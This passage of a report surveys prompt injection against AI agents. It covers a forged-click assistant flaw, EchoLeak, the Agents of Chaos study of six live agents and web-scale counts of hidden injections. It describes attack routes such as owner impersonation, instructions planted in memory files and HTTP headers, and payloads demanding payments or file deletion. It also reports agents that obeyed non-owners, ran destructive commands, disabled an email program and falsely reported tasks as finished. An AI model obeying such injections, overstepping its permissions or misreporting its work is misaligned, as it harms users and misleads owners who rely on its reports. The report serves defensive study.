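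In the other cases, free text got past a check on its content. In this case, the forged click could only start a task from a fixed list, which is about as strict a content constraint as a designer can impose, but the assistant didn't check where the click came from. Browsers mark clicks generated by scripts, so the assistant could have checked for that mark before starting a task. Limiting what a message can contain therefore doesn't remove the need to verify who sent it, at least when one of the permitted requests gives access to a person's mail.

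Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", a mode in which the assistant reads the data silently. In the default mode, the user would see an approval prompt without having asked for anything, which might alert them. The attacker must also first get an extension into the victim's browser, which is more work than sending an email.

### Why advisories do not give a rate

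An advisory records that an attack worked at least once. If researchers try 10,000 attacks on one product and two on another, and one attack succeeds against each, both products get one advisory, although the first resisted far better. Researchers rarely publish failed attacks and vendors rarely publish blocked attempts, so outsiders cannot tell how many attacks were tried. Famous products also attract more researchers, so they get more advisories for the same quality of defence.

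Harm is easy to undercount too. In EchoLeak, the assistant's answer did not mention the attacker's email, and a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. A company that lost data this way might never connect the loss to its assistant. The O'Reilly article warns that each uneventful day makes the next risky connection feel safer. A lack of known victims is reassuring only if somebody could have noticed one. Microsoft may have been able to do so with EchoLeak, because the final version of the attack sent the data through one of Microsoft's own services.

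The failures themselves are less open to doubt, because whoever found each one had to show the vendor a working attack. They also involve combinations of weaknesses that laboratory tests of single defences miss. A benchmark that tested only Copilot's classifier would have found the rewording problem but missed the role of the Teams service.

### Twenty researchers and six live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied six agents that ran continuously and dealt with many people. They built the agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and gave each one its own virtual machine, storage and access to email and Discord. Four agents used the open model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in early 2026, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to break them by impersonating people, exhausting resources or planting instructions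 in files and memory.

The agents could run any command on their machines, and some had administrator rights. Each had an owner who controlled it, but other people could also send it messages. The agents could rewrite the files that held their operating instructions. OpenClaw loads these files into the model's context on every turn, so anyone who persuades an agent to edit them can influence its later work.

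The study describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices on to one another. In one case, someone posed as an agent's owner. Shapira and colleagues stress that a displayed name is different from verified authority, a distinction that a source check would enforce. In another case, an agent that lacked a tool for deleting emails disabled its email program to protect a secret, without reliably checking that the secret was gone. Several agents reported tasks as finished when the machine's state showed otherwise, which would have misled an owner who relied on their reports about the damage.

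The study also describes five attempts that failed. In one, an agent refused a forged system broadcast in more than 14 variations. In others, agents declined to help with email spoofing or resisted social engineering. These refusals suggest that models can recognise some forged control messages without any added defence. But the broadcast variations all used the same idea, so they tested the agent much less than as many different ideas would have. In tests by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, a forged quotation from the user succeeded where a plain claim of permission had failed.

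The study's eleven failures and five refusals can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the researchers selected representative cases from a much larger number of conversations. The set-up was also unusually permissive, and the participants were encouraged to attack. A company that gave its agents narrow permissions should see fewer serious failures. One that installed OpenClaw on an employee's own computer might see worse ones, because by default the agent could reach all the files and credentials there. The study used virtual machines, which kept any damage away from personal computers.

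People started most of the agents' actions, and the features that let agents act on a schedule often malfunctioned. The study therefore provides more evidence about agents that respond to many people than about agents that work alone for days.

### Counting injections on the public web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest count of injections found by searching for them directly. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They found 27,860 matches, many of them in articles and tutorials about prompt injection. After reviewing the matches in groups or one at a time, they kept the 12,075 that functioned as instructions to a machine.

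These injections were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample. Two services that scan internet-connected machines supplied about 3,300 more, for a total of 15,387. The additional cases came from targeted searches, so they help describe the injections but can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

The table shows what the injections asked for. One injection can have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

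| Purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted content from reuse | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or system prompts | 13 | 10 |

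Only 13 injections were designed to extract information, nine of them targeting the system prompt. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting files or databases. Site operators placed about 81 per cent of the injections in the Common Crawl sample, while comments and other user contributions to forums and social media accounted for under 2 per cent. Much of what the study classes as offensive may therefore be resistance to scraping. The most common template, used 3,504 times, is an instruction to return random numbers, which a site owner could plausibly use to spoil a scraper's data.

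About 87 per cent of the injections were invisible to human visitors. More than half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Others were in comments in the page's code or in text that the site had made tiny, transparent or the same colour as the background. Hiding text does not prove bad intent, because a site owner has no reason to show people a message meant only for machines.

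Khodayari and colleagues checked earlier copies of the same pages and found that 66 per cent of those archived a year before already contained an injection. This shows that injections last, but it is weak evidence of how their number has grown, because the sample leaves out every page whose owner had removed an injection before October 2025.

### Is the number rising?

Google repeatedly scanned Common Crawl and found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Its researchers searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match and checked the results by hand. Besides malicious text, they found pranks, attempts to influence search results and notes asking AI tools to add context to their summaries.

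The increase is hard to interpret because Google gives no absolute numbers. A rise from 100 cases to 132 would mean much less than one from 10,000 to 13,200. Each edition of the archive also covers a different set of pages. If Google counted pages rather than sites, one site owner who added an injection to a shared page template could create hundreds of cases, and a few such owners could account for the whole rise. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. That forecast is reasonable, but three months of data provide little support for it.

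Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in the same week of April 2026, examines ten injections from live websites but doesn't report a trend or a total. One injection contains instructions for an agent to make a $5,000 PayPal payment, another directs the agent to a donation link, and a third contains a command to delete files. Sewani considers the payment text ready for immediate use because it specifies the amount, the link and the steps.

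Some of the other examples look less threatening. One hidden passage contains a copyright ban on AI systems using the page and an instruction to write a poem about corn instead. Another contains instructions to credit the site's author and mention cows repeatedly. Sewani infers that organised tools were used because several sites share a template, but people also copy amusing text from one another. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95 per cent of all their cases, including the defensive ones, so reuse alone is weak evidence of a criminal campaign. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

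There are signs that this could change. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes disguised injections it observed on the web in *Fooling AI Agents*, though Khodayari and colleagues point out that the report does not estimate how common they are. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to attack agents this way.

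### From attempts to harm

An injection on a web page takes effect only if an agent reads it, obeys it and has the permissions to carry it out. Khodayari and colleagues tested how often models obey, using 100 of their injections. They gave each page to 13 models in four forms and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected text in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent.

| Form of the page | Injection followed | No usable answer |
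|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Complete server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the model has less reason to distrust that passage. Small models did worst, following 8 per cent of the injections in plain text. The rates for HTML and complete responses were low partly because some models could not process the longest pages. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's answer does not mean that the attack failed.

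These rates may understate the risk for text that reaches the model. Headers are in the complete response but not in the page's visible text, so the models could not have followed any header injections in the plain-text runs. The test also used text that website owners had already written, much of it old and crude, and an attacker who revised it to work on a particular model would succeed more often. On the other hand, the models were only asked to summarise a page. A model that follows a request for random numbers might refuse to send money, and the test gave it no tools for sending money.

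Web counts also miss the channels used in the most serious demonstrations. The attack on Copilot came by email and the one on Agentforce through a private form, and neither kind of text appears in a public archive. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and a malicious site can show its injection only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else. The phrase lists would probably also miss an email like the one in EchoLeak, which never mentions AI or earlier instructions.

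Neither Google nor Forcepoint documents a victim. To establish harm, an investigator would have to link a page or message to what an agent did after reading it. That information is in the agent's logs, which belong to the vendor or the customer, and a company that finds an attack there has little incentive to publish it.
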